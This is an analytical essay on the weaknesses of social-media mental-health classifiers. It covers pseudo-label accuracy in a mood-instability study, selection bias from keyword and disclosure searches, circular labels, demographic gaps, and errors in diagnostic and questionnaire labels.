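*Inferring Mood Instability on Social Media by Leveraging Ecological Momentary Assessments* reports in its abstract that its model inferred mood instability in Twitter users with 96% accuracy and F1. The abstract does not specify which labels the model's predictions were compared with. In their presentation slides, Saha and colleagues describe the Twitter data as unlabelled, and they collected mood ratings only from the students. The only labels they describe for the 19,000 users are the pseudo-labels, so the 96% almost certainly measures how often the final classifier agreed with those pseudo-labels.

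High agreement is easy to reach, because K-means with two clusters draws a straight boundary. An account with features x belongs to the first cluster if it is closer to the centre c₁ than to c₂, which means that

2x·(c₂ − c₁) < |c₂|² − |c₁|²

The left side is a weighted sum of the account's features, and the right side is a fixed number. A linear SVM learns rules of this form, so given the same features, it could in principle reproduce the clusters perfectly, even if they reflected something unrelated to mental health, such as whether the user is a football fan.

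The 96% would also stay the same if the first classifier had swapped the labels of the two cluster centres. Suppose one cluster has 10,000 accounts, of which 7,000 belong to people with highly unstable moods, and the other has 9,000 accounts, of which 2,700 do. The table assumes that the final classifier disagrees with 4% of the pseudo-labels, at the same rate for correct and incorrect ones.

| | Centres labelled correctly | Both centres labelled wrongly |
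|---|---|---|
| Accounts labelled highly unstable | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Pseudo-labels that match people's real moods | 13,300 (70%) | 5,700 (30%) |
| Final classifier's agreement with the pseudo-labels | 96% | 96% |
| Final classifier's agreement with people's real moods | 68% | 32% |

In the last column, the classifier is wrong about two people in three, but its reported accuracy is still 96%. The F1 score averaged over the two labels would also stay the same.

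As a rough estimate, if the first classifier had a 68% chance of labelling each centre correctly, and the two chances were independent, it would get both right 46% of the time and both wrong 10% of the time. Otherwise, it would give both centres the same label, which can't have happened here because the final classifier uses both labels. Excluding those cases, the chance of a swap is about 18%. The real risk could be higher or lower, because averages may be easier to label than individuals, but these averages came from a different platform and population.

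A few Twitter users with mood ratings could have exposed a swap. If a classifier had been right about 20 of 30 such users, the confidence interval for its accuracy would have been 49% to 81%, well above the 32% in the last column. Ten of the Georgia Tech students had supplied about 1,500 tweets, but Saha and colleagues' slides include no test on them. A test on ten people would have been very imprecise, but it would have been the only one to use both tweets and measured moods. The slides also give no accuracy for the final classifier on the 23 Facebook users.

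### Stability across rounds

Saha and colleagues had other reasons to trust the final classifier, including its stability. They ran both classifiers on the Twitter users in five rounds of cross-validation and recorded the share of each group labelled highly unstable.

| Twitter group | First classifier: average (range) | Final classifier: average (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed bipolar disorder | 62% (44% to 70%) | 63% (63% to 64%) |
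| Disclosed borderline personality disorder | 54% (34% to 64%) | 62% (61% to 63%) |
| Controls | 38% (25% to 46%) | 37% (36% to 37%) |

(The first classifier's averages are calculated from the five rounds. The averages printed on the slide are 6 to 10 points lower and do not match them.)

The first classifier's results varied between rounds far more than chance differences among thousands of Twitter users could explain. In one round it labelled 46% of the controls as highly unstable, and in another it gave that label to only 44% of the people who had disclosed bipolar disorder. The results probably varied because each round left a different few students out of the training data.

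Self-training removed almost all of this variation, which is useful for anyone who needs consistent output, but consistent labels can still be wrong. If the centres' labels were swapped, the share for bipolar disorder would be about 37% instead of 63%, and it would vary just as little from round to round. If the researchers relabelled the centres in every round, the stable results at least mean that five overlapping sets of students led to the same two labels.

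### Similar words on Facebook and Twitter

Saha and colleagues also checked whether the language in student Facebook posts and public tweets was similar enough for a classifier trained on the posts to work on the tweets. They compared word vectors (embeddings) using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.90 between Facebook and Twitter, and 0.95 between college students and the general population.

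A low value would have been a strong warning against the transfer, so the check was worth making. A high value suggests that people use words in much the same way on both platforms, but it can't establish that the words have the same connection with mood. For example, "exhausted" could mean the same thing on both platforms even if students with unstable moods use it often among Facebook friends and avoid it in public tweets. Seabrook and colleagues found opposite correlations on the two platforms, and although those results are uncertain, they are a reason to take this possibility seriously.

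Two members of Saha's team later worked on a 2024 study, *Leveraging Social Media to Predict COVID-19–Induced Disruptions to Mental Well-Being*, that gives another reason. In it, Das Swain argued that people manage the impression they make in public posts, which can hide their mental state, and that private Facebook data has less of this problem. The study used 4,124 Facebook posts from 43 students to predict whether their self-rated mental health had worsened since before the pandemic, with an F1 of 0.79. It trained and tested only on participants and did not extend the labels to the public.

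### The difference between disclosers and controls

The difference between the groups is the finding with the most obvious clinical appeal. According to the abstract, users who disclosed either disorder were twice as likely as controls to have high mood instability. The final classifier put 63% and 62% of the two disorder groups in the high-instability category, against 37% of controls, which is a ratio of about 1.7.

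This is the direction psychiatrists would expect, which is evidence against swapped labels. If the centres had been swapped, 63% of the controls would have counted as highly unstable and only 37% of the people with bipolar disorder. But naming the two clusters at random would still have given the expected direction half the time. The size of the gap between the two groups comes from the clusters, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier learned from the students.

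The first classifier's results are better evidence, even though they varied between rounds. In all five rounds, the share of users it labelled highly unstable was highest in the bipolar group, lower in the borderline group and lowest among the controls. The rounds overlap, so they aren't five independent confirmations, but what the classifier learned from the students seems to separate disclosers from controls.

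The classifier may be detecting personal writing rather than mood instability. Searching for self-disclosure selects people who write openly about their health, while a random stream can include people who tweet mostly about sport or the news. Such a classifier would label more of the disclosers as having unstable moods, even if their moods were no less stable than the controls'. The researchers' comparison of the "high" and "low" accounts hints at something similar. Of the five kinds of language they compared, words about emotion differed least (83%) and words about thinking differed most (521%), though the slides do not show how they calculated these percentages.

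Psychologists had connected patterns of emotional change with mental health, but according to *Language and Mental Health* (2023), nobody knew whether the same connection held for emotional change in what people write. The paper compared tweets from people who had disclosed one of seven conditions with tweets from controls.

### Keeping a human-labelled test set

Researchers who use self-training can set aside some human-labelled cases at the start and test every later classifier on them, rather than on pseudo-labels. If a classifier's labels are reversed, its accuracy on those cases will be very low.

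Farruque, Goebel and colleagues (2022), in *Depression Symptoms Modelling from Social Media Text*, did this for a classifier that detects ten symptoms of depression in individual tweets. They started with 42,691 tweets from users who had disclosed depression or whom annotators had judged to be depressed. Earlier classifiers voted on which tweets were depressive and selected 6,077. Four annotators, including a practising clinician and someone with a doctorate in psychiatry, then labelled 1,500 of the selected tweets. The majority decided each label, and the clinician decided when there was no majority.

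The annotators found no evidence of depression in 785 of the 1,500 tweets (52%). If a team had used the earlier classifiers' choices as pseudo-labels, more than half of the "depressive" tweets in its training set would have been mislabelled, in the annotators' judgement. A model trained and tested on those labels could still have scored highly.

The annotators' labels were also imperfect. Average agreement between pairs of annotators, measured by kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.39 to 0.53 across labels and was highest for suicidal thoughts.

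Of the remaining tweets, 539 expressed at least one specific symptom. Farruque and colleagues trained the first model on 377 of these and kept 162 for testing. They then used the model to find more symptom tweets in the larger collection, added those to the training data, retrained the model, and scored each new version on the same 162 tweets.

The first model, built on the general-purpose language model BERT, did poorly on the test, with an average F1 of 0.12 across the ten symptoms and no correctly identified tweets for six of them. A version built on a model trained on mental-health text did better, and the researchers report that the final models were significantly more accurate than the initial ones. Some symptoms had very few test cases, with only four tweets about weight change and five about anhedonia (loss of pleasure), so the test provides little evidence of how well the models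 detect those symptoms. Checking every version against the same tweets can also inflate the final score slightly if the researchers use the results to decide when to stop.

A more recent study used a larger test set and produced its pseudo-labels without human labels. Zidi, in a 2026 article in the *Journal of King Saud University – Computer and Information Sciences*, classified posts as showing mania, depression or a normal mood. Flan-T5, a language model, generated several labels for each post. Zidi took the majority label and kept only posts whose labels largely agreed. The test set was a separate group of 500 posts labelled by clinicians.

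The pseudo-labels matched the clinicians' labels with an accuracy of 0.870, compared with 0.538 for the best alternative labelling method. With 500 posts, the interval around 0.870 is roughly 0.84 to 0.90. It is unclear from the abstract whether this figure excludes posts on which the model's proposals differed. If it does, it is less impressive, because those posts are probably the hardest. The lowest F1 for any of the three moods was 0.830 for the pseudo-labels and 0.165 for the alternative, so the pseudo-labels' high accuracy did not come from ignoring one mood.

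| Study | Source of the first labels | What the researchers labelled automatically | Labels used for the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | Mood ratings by 23 students | Over 19,000 Twitter users | Almost certainly pseudo-labels |
| Farruque and colleagues | Human annotation of 377 tweets | Tweets by users identified as depressed | Human annotation of 162 tweets |
| Zidi | A language model's proposals | Social media posts | Clinicians' labels for 500 posts |

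Saha and colleagues nevertheless attempted something harder than the other two studies did. They tried to infer a lasting characteristic of a person from self-reported moods, whereas the annotators and clinicians in the other studies judged only what a post expressed. A classifier can match a clinician's reading of "haven't slept in three days" perfectly and still be wrong about whether the writer is manic, has a newborn or is joking.

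## Whom keyword and hashtag searches select

A search for "I was diagnosed with depression" finds people who have posted that sentence publicly. They may well have depression, but many other people with depression would never post it. If willingness to post it correlates with other writing habits, a classifier trained on these accounts will learn those habits too. Recruiting participants also selects some people over others, but in different ways.

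### How selection changes what a classifier learns

A keyword search can find someone with depression only if that person uses the platform, posts publicly, writes about mental health and uses the searched words. Each condition can favour some kinds of people over others. Kelley and colleagues cite evidence that social media users are younger and more affluent than the general population, and that 10% of Twitter users write 80% of the tweets.

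Researchers want to know how people with a condition write, which is P(features | condition). A search instead shows them how people write if they have the condition and the search has found them, which is P(features | condition, selected). Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(features | condition, selected) = P(features | condition) × P(selected | features, condition) / P(selected | condition)

They are equal only if the search is equally likely to find people with the condition however they write. This is unlikely with a keyword search, because it finds people by what they write.

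In this invented example, 10,000 people have depression. Of these, 2,000 write openly about their feelings and 8,000 are more reserved.

| People with depression who... | Open writers | Reserved writers | Share who write openly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exist in the population | 2,000 | 8,000 | 20% |
| Use the platform | 600 | 1,600 | 27% |
| Post publicly | 420 | 640 | 40% |
| Write about mental health | 210 | 64 | 77% |
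| Use the searched words | 42 | 8 | 84% |

Suppose a classifier flags everyone who writes openly about their feelings, and 10% of people without depression do so. Its specificity is 90%. Its sensitivity is 84% among the people the search finds, but only 40% among all the people with depression who post publicly. For a yes-or-no classifier, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so it is 0.87 for the first group and 0.65 for the second. Internal validation would give 0.87. Finding 5,000 accounts instead of 50 would only make the 84% estimate more precise.

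A search also selects among people who don't have the condition. If a team applies a participant-trained classifier to everyone who has tweeted the word "depression", the healthy people will include charity workers, worried parents and people who have recovered. All of them have used the word, while many of the healthy participants in the training data never did. The classifier will probably flag a larger share of healthy people than it did in the original study.

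### What keyword and hashtag searches return

Many posts about depression don't describe the writer's own depression. For *A content analysis of depression-related Tweets* (2016), Cavazos-Rehg and colleagues read a random sample of 2,000 tweets containing "depressed" or "depression", with or without a hashtag. The most common theme was support or helpful information, found in 40% of the tweets. Another 32% disclosed feelings of depression. After setting aside trivial uses of the word, the researchers judged that two-thirds of the tweets expressed a symptom or thoughts consistent with struggling with depression.

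Mowery (2017), in *Understanding Depressive Symptoms and Psychosocial Stressors on Twitter*, reported a much lower figure from a much broader search. The study searched for 110 words that might suggest depression, such as "tired", "lost" and "broke", and took 300 matching tweets from each day of March 2013. Three annotators with backgrounds in psychology or biomedical informatics labelled the 9,300 tweets for symptoms of depression and for stressful events such as losing a job. They found no evidence of clinical depression in 72% of the tweets. For example, a tweet about an economic depression matched the search but was not about the writer's mood.

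The two studies used different keywords and coding rules, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but the choice of keywords clearly matters. In Mowery's data, 81% of the matches came from keywords that indicated depression or a related stressor less than 40% of the time. Only three keywords did so at least 80% of the time, and they supplied 13 of the 9,549 matches.

The same words were more reliable when people who had disclosed a depression diagnosis used them. Mowery's team labelled about ten tweets from each of 100 such users, all posted after the disclosure. Among these users, 70% of matches came from words that were right at least 60% of the time, compared with 8% in the general search. The comparison rests on only 241 matches and one annotator, but it illustrates why a classifier may not carry over from one sample to another. For example, "tired" may be a useful sign of depression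 among disclosers but nearly useless among everyone who tweets the word.

Even among users who disclosed depression, 75% of tweets showed no evidence of it. Anyone who labels all of these users' posts as depressive would therefore mislabel most of them, even if every disclosure were true.

Hashtag searches return posts from organisations as well as individuals. *Use of Twitter to monitor attitudes toward depression and schizophrenia* categorised about 6,000 tweets with #depression. Resources for consumers made up 34% and advertising 20%, while only 16% described personal experience. Among tweets with #schizophrenia, 10% described personal experience.

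A more personal hashtag seems to return more personal posts. For *#MyDepressionLooksLike*, Lachmar, Wittenborn and colleagues (2017) collected 3,225 original tweets with that hashtag. They removed public service announcements, spam and tweets that linked to pictures or videos, which left 1,978 tweets, mostly about symptoms and struggles. Removing the tweets with pictures or videos makes the text easier to interpret, but it also excludes people who express their depression in pictures.

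### Who discloses a diagnosis

A search for first-person statements avoids most of the advertising. Jagfeld, Lobban and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding who uses Reddit*, searched for people who said a professional had diagnosed them with bipolar disorder. They used 145 phrase patterns to find these statements and 74 exclusion patterns to remove others, such as "she's diagnosed" and self-diagnoses. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the resulting accounts and judged 97 of the statements to be genuine reports of a bipolar diagnosis, though they couldn't verify the diagnoses.

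The 19,685 Reddit users Jagfeld and colleagues found who had disclosed a bipolar diagnosis differed from Reddit users in general. An estimated 82% lived in the United States, which supplied about half of Reddit's traffic. That estimate is rough, because the method identified the right country for only 78% of the users they checked. About 52% of those whose gender the researchers could infer were women, although a survey of American adults on Reddit had found that two-thirds were men. Since bipolar disorder is about equally common in men and women, the researchers suggest that women with the diagnosis are more likely than men with it to use Reddit, to disclose the diagnosis, or both.

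Researchers then narrow the search results further. For *How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched Reddit posts from 2024 for 41 disclosure phrases combined with mental-health terms, and kept fewer than 1% of the users they found.

| Requirement | Authors left |
|---|---|
| A disclosure phrase and a mental-health term | 83,140 |
| At least 20 posts, and a diagnosis phrase with a named condition | 10,088 |
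| An explicit first-person disclosure | 3,784 |
| One of eight common conditions, and at least five earlier posts | 1,881 |
| A clear disclosure of one condition only | 739 |

Most of the people excluded in the last step had mentioned more than one of the eight conditions. Leaving them out makes the labels cleaner but may make the sample less typical. Half of the people who disclosed bipolar disorder in Jagfeld and colleagues' study reported another diagnosis, and in an international survey they cite, about three-quarters of people with bipolar disorder met the criteria for another disorder. A classifier trained on people with a single condition may be less accurate for people with several.

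Posts written near a disclosure may also differ from earlier ones. Ma and colleagues removed each person's disclosure and counted words about condition-related difficulties in the surrounding posts. In the year before disclosure, such language peaked in the final month for six of the eight conditions, and it persisted afterwards. However, none of the eight conditions showed a statistically significant difference between the same people's posts from six to twelve months before disclosure and those from the final month. The word lists also missed much of the relevant language that human readers recognised. The evidence for a peak is weak, but it gives researchers a reason to check whether their results depend on how close the posts are to the disclosure.

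Disclosures can also change when the platform changes. For *X-pressing Intimacy*, Pal, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected about 824,000 tweets containing any of 40 phrases about having a mental-health condition or suicidal thoughts. They compared tweets from before Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 with tweets from the three months after. The share of sadness words in these disclosures fell by 18%, and the share of anxiety words fell by 24%. First-person singular pronouns rose by 11% in the disclosures but fell by 7% in a comparison sample of general tweets.

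Pal and colleagues also used a language model to classify how much personal detail each tweet revealed. Disclosures of borderline personality disorder shifted towards brief statements with little detail, and this was the only condition whose shift away from moderately personal disclosures differed significantly from the change in general tweets. They couldn't determine whether the same people had begun to write differently or different people had begun to disclose. The same search phrases returned different language after the sale, so a classifier trained on people who disclosed earlier could become less accurate even if the conditions themselves hadn't changed.

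### When the search words are also features

A label is circular when it comes from the same text that supplies the features. Every tweet found by searching for "I have anxiety" contains "I" and "anxiety". In a 15-word tweet, each of those words makes up 6.7% of the text. The search therefore guarantees that a LIWC-based classifier will associate having anxiety with using many anxiety words. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that their search phrases contribute directly to their LIWC scores.

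Labels from online communities can create a milder version of the problem. In *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, Huynh and Pham (2026) used posts from four Reddit forums, on anxiety, depression, bipolar disorder and suicidal thoughts, and labelled each post by its forum. They found that 69% of posts in the anxiety forum contained "anxiety" or a variant of it. They tested how well classifiers could identify the forum of held-out posts from the same dataset, once with the original text and once with the names of all four conditions deleted.

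| Classifier | F1 for anxiety, original text | F1 with condition names deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Word and phrase counts | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| MentalBERT, trained on the forum posts | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on the forum posts | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.6-luna, given only instructions | 0.81 | 0.72 |

Huynh and Pham suggest that training on these posts may have taught the small Qwen model to rely on the condition names, while GPT-5.6-luna was not trained on the forum labels. But the models differ in many other ways, so the experiment can't confirm this. The trained models were also not trained on text with the names deleted, so some of their drop in performance may come from the odd sentences that deletion leaves.

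*Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) includes a check on that second problem. Its classifier assigned posts to categories such as depression and schizophrenia, with an average F1 of 0.844 on held-out posts from the same dataset. Masking condition names reduced this to 0.753. On the 55% of posts that named no condition, which masking left unchanged, it was 0.792. If those posts were otherwise similar to the rest, a large part of the loss from masking came from the unnatural text it produced.

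### Questionnaire and keyword labels on the same accounts

Differences between studies could have many causes, because the people, platforms and methods all vary. Kelley and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the same people both kinds of label. They recruited 1,450 people and analysed 1,006, after excluding those who failed an attention check, had too few days of tweets or wrote mostly in other languages. The participants completed nine questionnaires, covering depression, generalised anxiety, social anxiety, schizotypy (traits that resemble mild symptoms of schizophrenia), obsessive-compulsive symptoms, eating disorders, apathy, alcohol abuse and impulsivity.

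The researchers converted each participant's tweets, retweets and likes from the previous year into LIWC features. A regression model trained on these features explained 2.5% of the variation in depression scores in the held-out test group. Age and gender were at least as informative. A model with age, gender and scrambled text features explained 3.9%, and replacing the scrambled features with the real ones raised this only to 4.5%.

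The model wasn't specific to depression either. On the test group's other questionnaires, its predictions explained 4.1% of the variation in generalised anxiety and 3.5% in schizotypy, both more than for depression. They explained as much of the variation in social anxiety as in depression, and about 1% in eating disorders, obsessive-compulsive symptoms and apathy. They didn't predict alcohol abuse or impulsivity.

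Mental-health problems tend to occur together, which partly explains why a model trained to detect one also picks up others. For example, people who score high on depression often score high on anxiety. A study that compares only depressed people with healthy controls cannot reveal this overlap, so researchers might mistake a general sign of distress for a sign of depression.

Kelley and colleagues then classified participants as depressed or not, once by a cut-off score on the depression questionnaire and once by whether they had posted any word beginning with "depress" in the past year, as 44% had. For the keyword version, they removed each participant's posts from every day on which the participant had used such a word, so the classifier's data excluded the posts that had produced the label. They trained a random forest on each set of labels and tested each one against labels of the same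 kind.

| | Questionnaire labels | Keyword labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57% | 83.6% |
| AUC | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Sensitivity | 52% | 76.9% |
| Specificity | 63% | 88.9% |

(The questionnaire figures match the result for the 476 participants with the most text. With all 1,006, accuracy was 58% and the AUC was 0.56.)

A reader who saw only the keyword column might conclude that Twitter reveals depression fairly well. But only half of the participants who had used the keyword scored above the questionnaire's cut-off. Judging from the reported sensitivity, specificity and accuracy, about 45% of all participants did. That would imply roughly the following counts:

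| | Used a "depress" word | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the questionnaire cut-off | 221 | 232 | 453 |
| Below the cut-off | 222 | 331 | 553 |

The keyword and questionnaire labels agree for about 55% of people, which is no better than labelling everyone as not depressed. The classifier predicts the keyword labels with 83.6% accuracy, but if its errors were unrelated to depression, it would match the questionnaire for about 53% of participants.

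The keyword label may be easier to predict partly because it reflects how much people post. About 2% of days with tweets included a "depress" word. If each day had that chance independently, someone with 10 days of tweets would have an 18% chance of being labelled depressed, and someone with 100 days an 87% chance. A classifier could then do well by recognising heavy users. People who mention depression may also post about related subjects on other days, and those posts stayed in the data.

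This study used dictionary counts, which are a crude way to represent language, and a modern language model might extract more from the same tweets. But the keyword classifier used the same type of features, so weak features alone can't explain why it did so much better. Participants' moods may also have changed during the year before they filled in the questionnaire.

### Removing mental-health posts and words

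The usual way to reduce circularity is to remove posts about mental health before training. *Detecting Linguistic Traces of Depression in Topic-Restricted Text* (Wolohan, Hiraga and colleagues, 2018) measured how this affects accuracy. The 4,947 depressed users had started a thread in Reddit's depression forum, and the 7,159 controls had started one in AskReddit, a general question-and-answer forum. The researchers trained and tested classifiers on the users' full public histories, then again without anything posted in 17 forums related to depression.

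| | All posts | Depression forums withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed users | 4,947 | 4,324 |
| Controls | 7,159 | 7,153 |
| Accuracy of the best classifier | 81.8% | 78.7% |
| AUC | 0.786 | 0.752 |

The drop is small, and Wolohan and colleagues conclude that such classifiers can still find traces of depression when people discuss other things. They had hoped to approximate people who hide their depression because of stigma, but everyone in the depressed group had already sought support in a public forum. The researchers acknowledge that people who feel more stigma may behave differently. Removing posts changes the features in the earlier formula but not the selection.

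The repair also removed 623 depressed users and six controls because they had fewer than 1,000 words left. The depressed users it removed had written little outside the depression forums, so the two columns describe slightly different groups.

Some differences between the groups remained after the posts were removed. First-person singular pronouns made up about 6.0% of the depressed users' words, down from 6.6% in their full histories but still above the controls' 4.9%. The depressed users' rate of sadness words also fell but stayed above the controls' rate. The remaining differences could be a real trace of depression, or they could reflect a more personal style among people who seek support online. The study has no comparison group of depressed people who don't seek support online.

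Removing words instead of posts can have even less effect. Jin and colleagues masked disorder names and clinical terms in their Weibo data, which they had labelled by community membership. Average F1 across seven disorders fell from 0.953 to 0.936 for posts to the communities, and from 0.842 to 0.833 for posts on users' own timelines. The scores of Huynh and Pham's models fell far more, possibly because those models had to distinguish between conditions, which makes the names especially useful. Jin and colleagues stress that their benchmark predicts membership of a community-derived group, not a clinical diagnosis. A high score after masking shows that the groups differ in more than their use of clinical terms, but the remaining differences are not necessarily symptoms.

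Aguirre and Dredze (2021), in *Qualitative Analysis of Depression Models by Demographics*, looked for topics that distinguished Twitter users who had disclosed depression from controls of similar estimated age and gender. The users who had disclosed depression wrote more about mental health, as expected, but also more about anime, video games, and the bands One Direction and 5 Seconds of Summer. The controls wrote more about sport and school. Many of these topics probably reflect who was disclosing depression on Twitter when the researchers collected the data. Filtering out clinical words would not remove topics such as boy bands. Several of the topics were also common among the people whom the classifiers got wrong.

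### Gaps by gender and race

If a search finds few people from some groups, a classifier has fewer examples of their writing to learn from. Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze (2021), in *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media*, examined two Twitter datasets in which the depressed users had disclosed a diagnosis. The smaller, CLPsych, had 475 depressed users and 475 controls, and the larger, Multitask, had 1,400 of each. Both datasets overrepresented women and white people compared with the researchers' estimate of depressed Twitter users in the United States. The training portion of CLPsych contained no Hispanic men.

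The researchers trained and tested classifiers within each dataset, using the disclosures as labels. They combined Black, Hispanic and Asian users into one group, people of colour, because the separate groups were too small. In CLPsych, F1 was 0.77 for white women, 0.76 for men of colour and 0.41 for women of colour. In Multitask, women of colour had the highest F1 of any group, 0.91, and men of colour had the lowest, 0.45.

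Such a large reversal between two similarly collected datasets suggests that the results depend heavily on which few people are in the smaller groups. The published error margins are narrow, at most 0.035 for these figures, but they describe the average over 100 resampled training sets and probably understate the uncertainty about performance on new people. F1 also depends on the share of depressed users in each group. The study provides stronger evidence that an overall score can hide large gaps between groups than that any particular group will always fare worst.

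The researchers also trained on equal numbers of people from each group in Multitask. F1 for men of colour rose only from 0.45 to 0.48, and it fell by 9 to 15 points for the other groups because balancing meant discarding much of their data. Matching the groups to national depression rates worked somewhat better, raising F1 for men of colour to about 0.55. Collecting more people from the missing groups should help more than discarding people from the others, but a self-disclosure search will still miss people from communities where people rarely announce a diagnosis.

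Another obstacle is that features may not carry the same information in every group. In CLPsych, depressed people of colour did not use first-person pronouns in more of their tweets than controls of colour did, although more frequent use of these pronouns is one of the best-known signs of depression in the field.

Classifiers also assigned the race and gender labels, with accuracies of 82% and 83%. To limit errors, Aguirre and colleagues kept only users whom the classifiers labelled with more than 95% confidence. This cutoff may have favoured people whose writing is stereotypical of their group. Two other labelling methods, including one based on users' names, gave similar results for the depression classifiers.

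### Who takes part in studies

Participant samples should face the same scrutiny, because they include only people who heard about a study, agreed to join it and supplied usable data. Of the 1,450 people Kelley and colleagues recruited, 1,395 came from Clickworker, a site for paid online tasks, and received €2.50 each. Two-thirds of the final sample were women. Roughly 45% scored above the depression cut-off, which also seems far from typical, given that Aguirre and colleagues cite an estimate of 8% for American adults. The questionnaire and its cut-off may explain part of that difference, but people who do paid surveys may also have more symptoms than average.

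Studies that recruit participants select people in other ways. Saha and colleagues' mood ratings came from students at one university, so they can't show how mood instability appears in a 50-year-old's writing. Seabrook and colleagues recruited people who had already downloaded a mood-tracking app, and 85% of them declined to share their social media data. People who post about things they want to keep private may be the most likely to refuse.

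Patients from a single hospital have at least had a professional assessment, but they also sought treatment and could get it. Aguirre and colleagues cite research showing that Black and Hispanic people are less likely than white people to receive treatment for depression, so a hospital sample can repeat some of the gaps in self-disclosure datasets. Clinical studies also tend to recruit older people than Reddit searches find. Jagfeld and colleagues compared the adult Reddit users in their sample, whose average age was 30, with participants in 55 bipolar treatment trials. In 89% of the trials, the participants' average age was above 30.

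Recruiting participants has two advantages. Researchers usually choose them without looking at the words in their posts, so the labels don't depend on those words. Cases and controls also tend to be recruited the same way. If Clickworker attracts people who write informally, it should attract such people both with and without depression, so informality won't look like a symptom. A team that compares disclosers with random accounts could mistake a difference like this for a symptom.

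Refusals can still leave a classifier's sensitivity very uncertain. Suppose that 15% of the depressed people invited to a study take part, and a classifier flags 70% of them. Its sensitivity among everyone invited would be 11% if it would have flagged none of those who refused, and 96% if it would have flagged all of them. The truth is unlikely to be near either extreme, but the study alone can't rule them out. Researchers can narrow the range by asking people who won't share their accounts to answer the questionnaire anyway, and by checking whether they differ from participants in age, symptoms or how often they post. Researchers using keyword searches can't follow up in this way because the searches don't identify the people they miss.

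## Errors in the diagnosis labels

Even a representative sample can have wrong labels. A depressed person may have a good fortnight just before filling in a questionnaire, and someone who announced a diagnosis in 2015 may have recovered by 2018. Such errors affect what a classifier learns. They can also make it look more or less accurate than it is, depending on whether they are related to what people write.

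| Label source | What it records | Period | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic interview | Whether a person meets the criteria for a condition | Usually the current episode | Clinicians disagree, and some interview formats find too many cases |
| Medical record | Whether someone entered a diagnosis code | Any time the person was a patient | Misses undiagnosed people and includes old diagnoses |
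| Questionnaire cut-off | Whether self-rated symptoms reach a set score | Two weeks for the PHQ-9 | Includes distressed people who don't meet the criteria |
| Reading of posts | Whether posts express symptoms | Whatever the posts cover | Misses people who hide symptoms, and readers disagree |
| Self-disclosure | Whether a person claims to have the condition or a diagnosis | Often unclear | Includes people who have recovered, and misses people who stay silent |

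### How often clinicians agree

Researchers usually treat a clinician's interview as the best available label, but two clinicians can diagnose the same patient differently. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* measured how often this happens with the criteria in DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses. At 11 academic centres, two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, without knowing any earlier diagnosis. They used their usual interview methods and then filled in a checklist of symptoms.

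The clinicians' agreement on major depression, measured by kappa, was 0.28 (95% interval 0.20 to 0.35). It ranged from 0.13 to 0.42 across the four sites that studied the condition. Agreement was higher for schizophrenia (0.46), bipolar I disorder (0.56) and post-traumatic stress disorder (0.67).

Clinicians at those four sites diagnosed major depression in about 30% of patients on average. At that rate, a kappa of 0.28 means that when one clinician diagnosed depression, the other agreed about half the time. When one clinician did not diagnose it, the other did about 22% of the time.

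Part of the disagreement may reflect real changes in the patients. David Kupfer, who chaired the DSM-5 task force, told Psychiatric News (2012) that symptoms of depression can fluctuate over several weeks, and that the DSM-5 field trials required two separate interviews. In many of the reliability tests for the previous edition, both clinicians watched the same videotaped interview, so the patient's answers could not differ. Still, the editorial *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5* calls the reliability of the major depression diagnosis "obviously a problem".

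### Questionnaires compared with interviews

*Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and colleagues, 2021) combined data on 44,503 people from 100 studies. Everyone had filled in the PHQ-9 and had a diagnostic interview within two weeks of it. The table shows how well the usual cut-off, a score of 10 or more, matched the diagnoses from three kinds of interview.

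| Type of interview | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Semistructured, designed for trained clinicians | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Fully structured, designed for lay interviewers | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| MINI, a brief fully structured interview | 0.74 | 0.89 |

The questionnaire is the same in every row. Its sensitivity probably looks lower in the last two because those interviews diagnose depression in some people whom a clinician would not consider depressed, and the questionnaire's negative results for those people count as missed cases.

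About 10% of the people in these studies had major depression. In a group of 1,000 people with that rate, a questionnaire with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.85 would label 220 people as depressed, and only 85 of them would have depression according to a semistructured interview. The other 135, or 61% of the labelled cases, would be errors. If half the group were depressed, only 15% of the labelled cases would be errors.

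The PHQ-9 can also be scored with an algorithm that follows the diagnostic criteria more closely. *The Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Algorithm for Screening* reports a sensitivity of 0.57 and a specificity of 0.95 for the original algorithm when compared with semistructured interviews. In the same group of 1,000 people, this algorithm would label about 100 as depressed instead of 220. Two teams could therefore give the same participants the same questionnaire, score it differently, and train their classifiers on quite different sets of cases.

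Choosing a cut-off from a small sample makes the labels even less consistent. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* found that the "optimal" cut-off ranged from 3 to 18 across the 100 individual studies. Half of those studies had 28 or fewer people with major depression.

### Records, readers and disclosures

A medical record shows depression only if the patient sought care, a clinician recognised the condition and someone entered the diagnosis code. The code may not describe the patient's current state either. Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues (2018) note in *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records* that the code can come from a patient's own report of past depression, without any clinical assessment or current symptoms.

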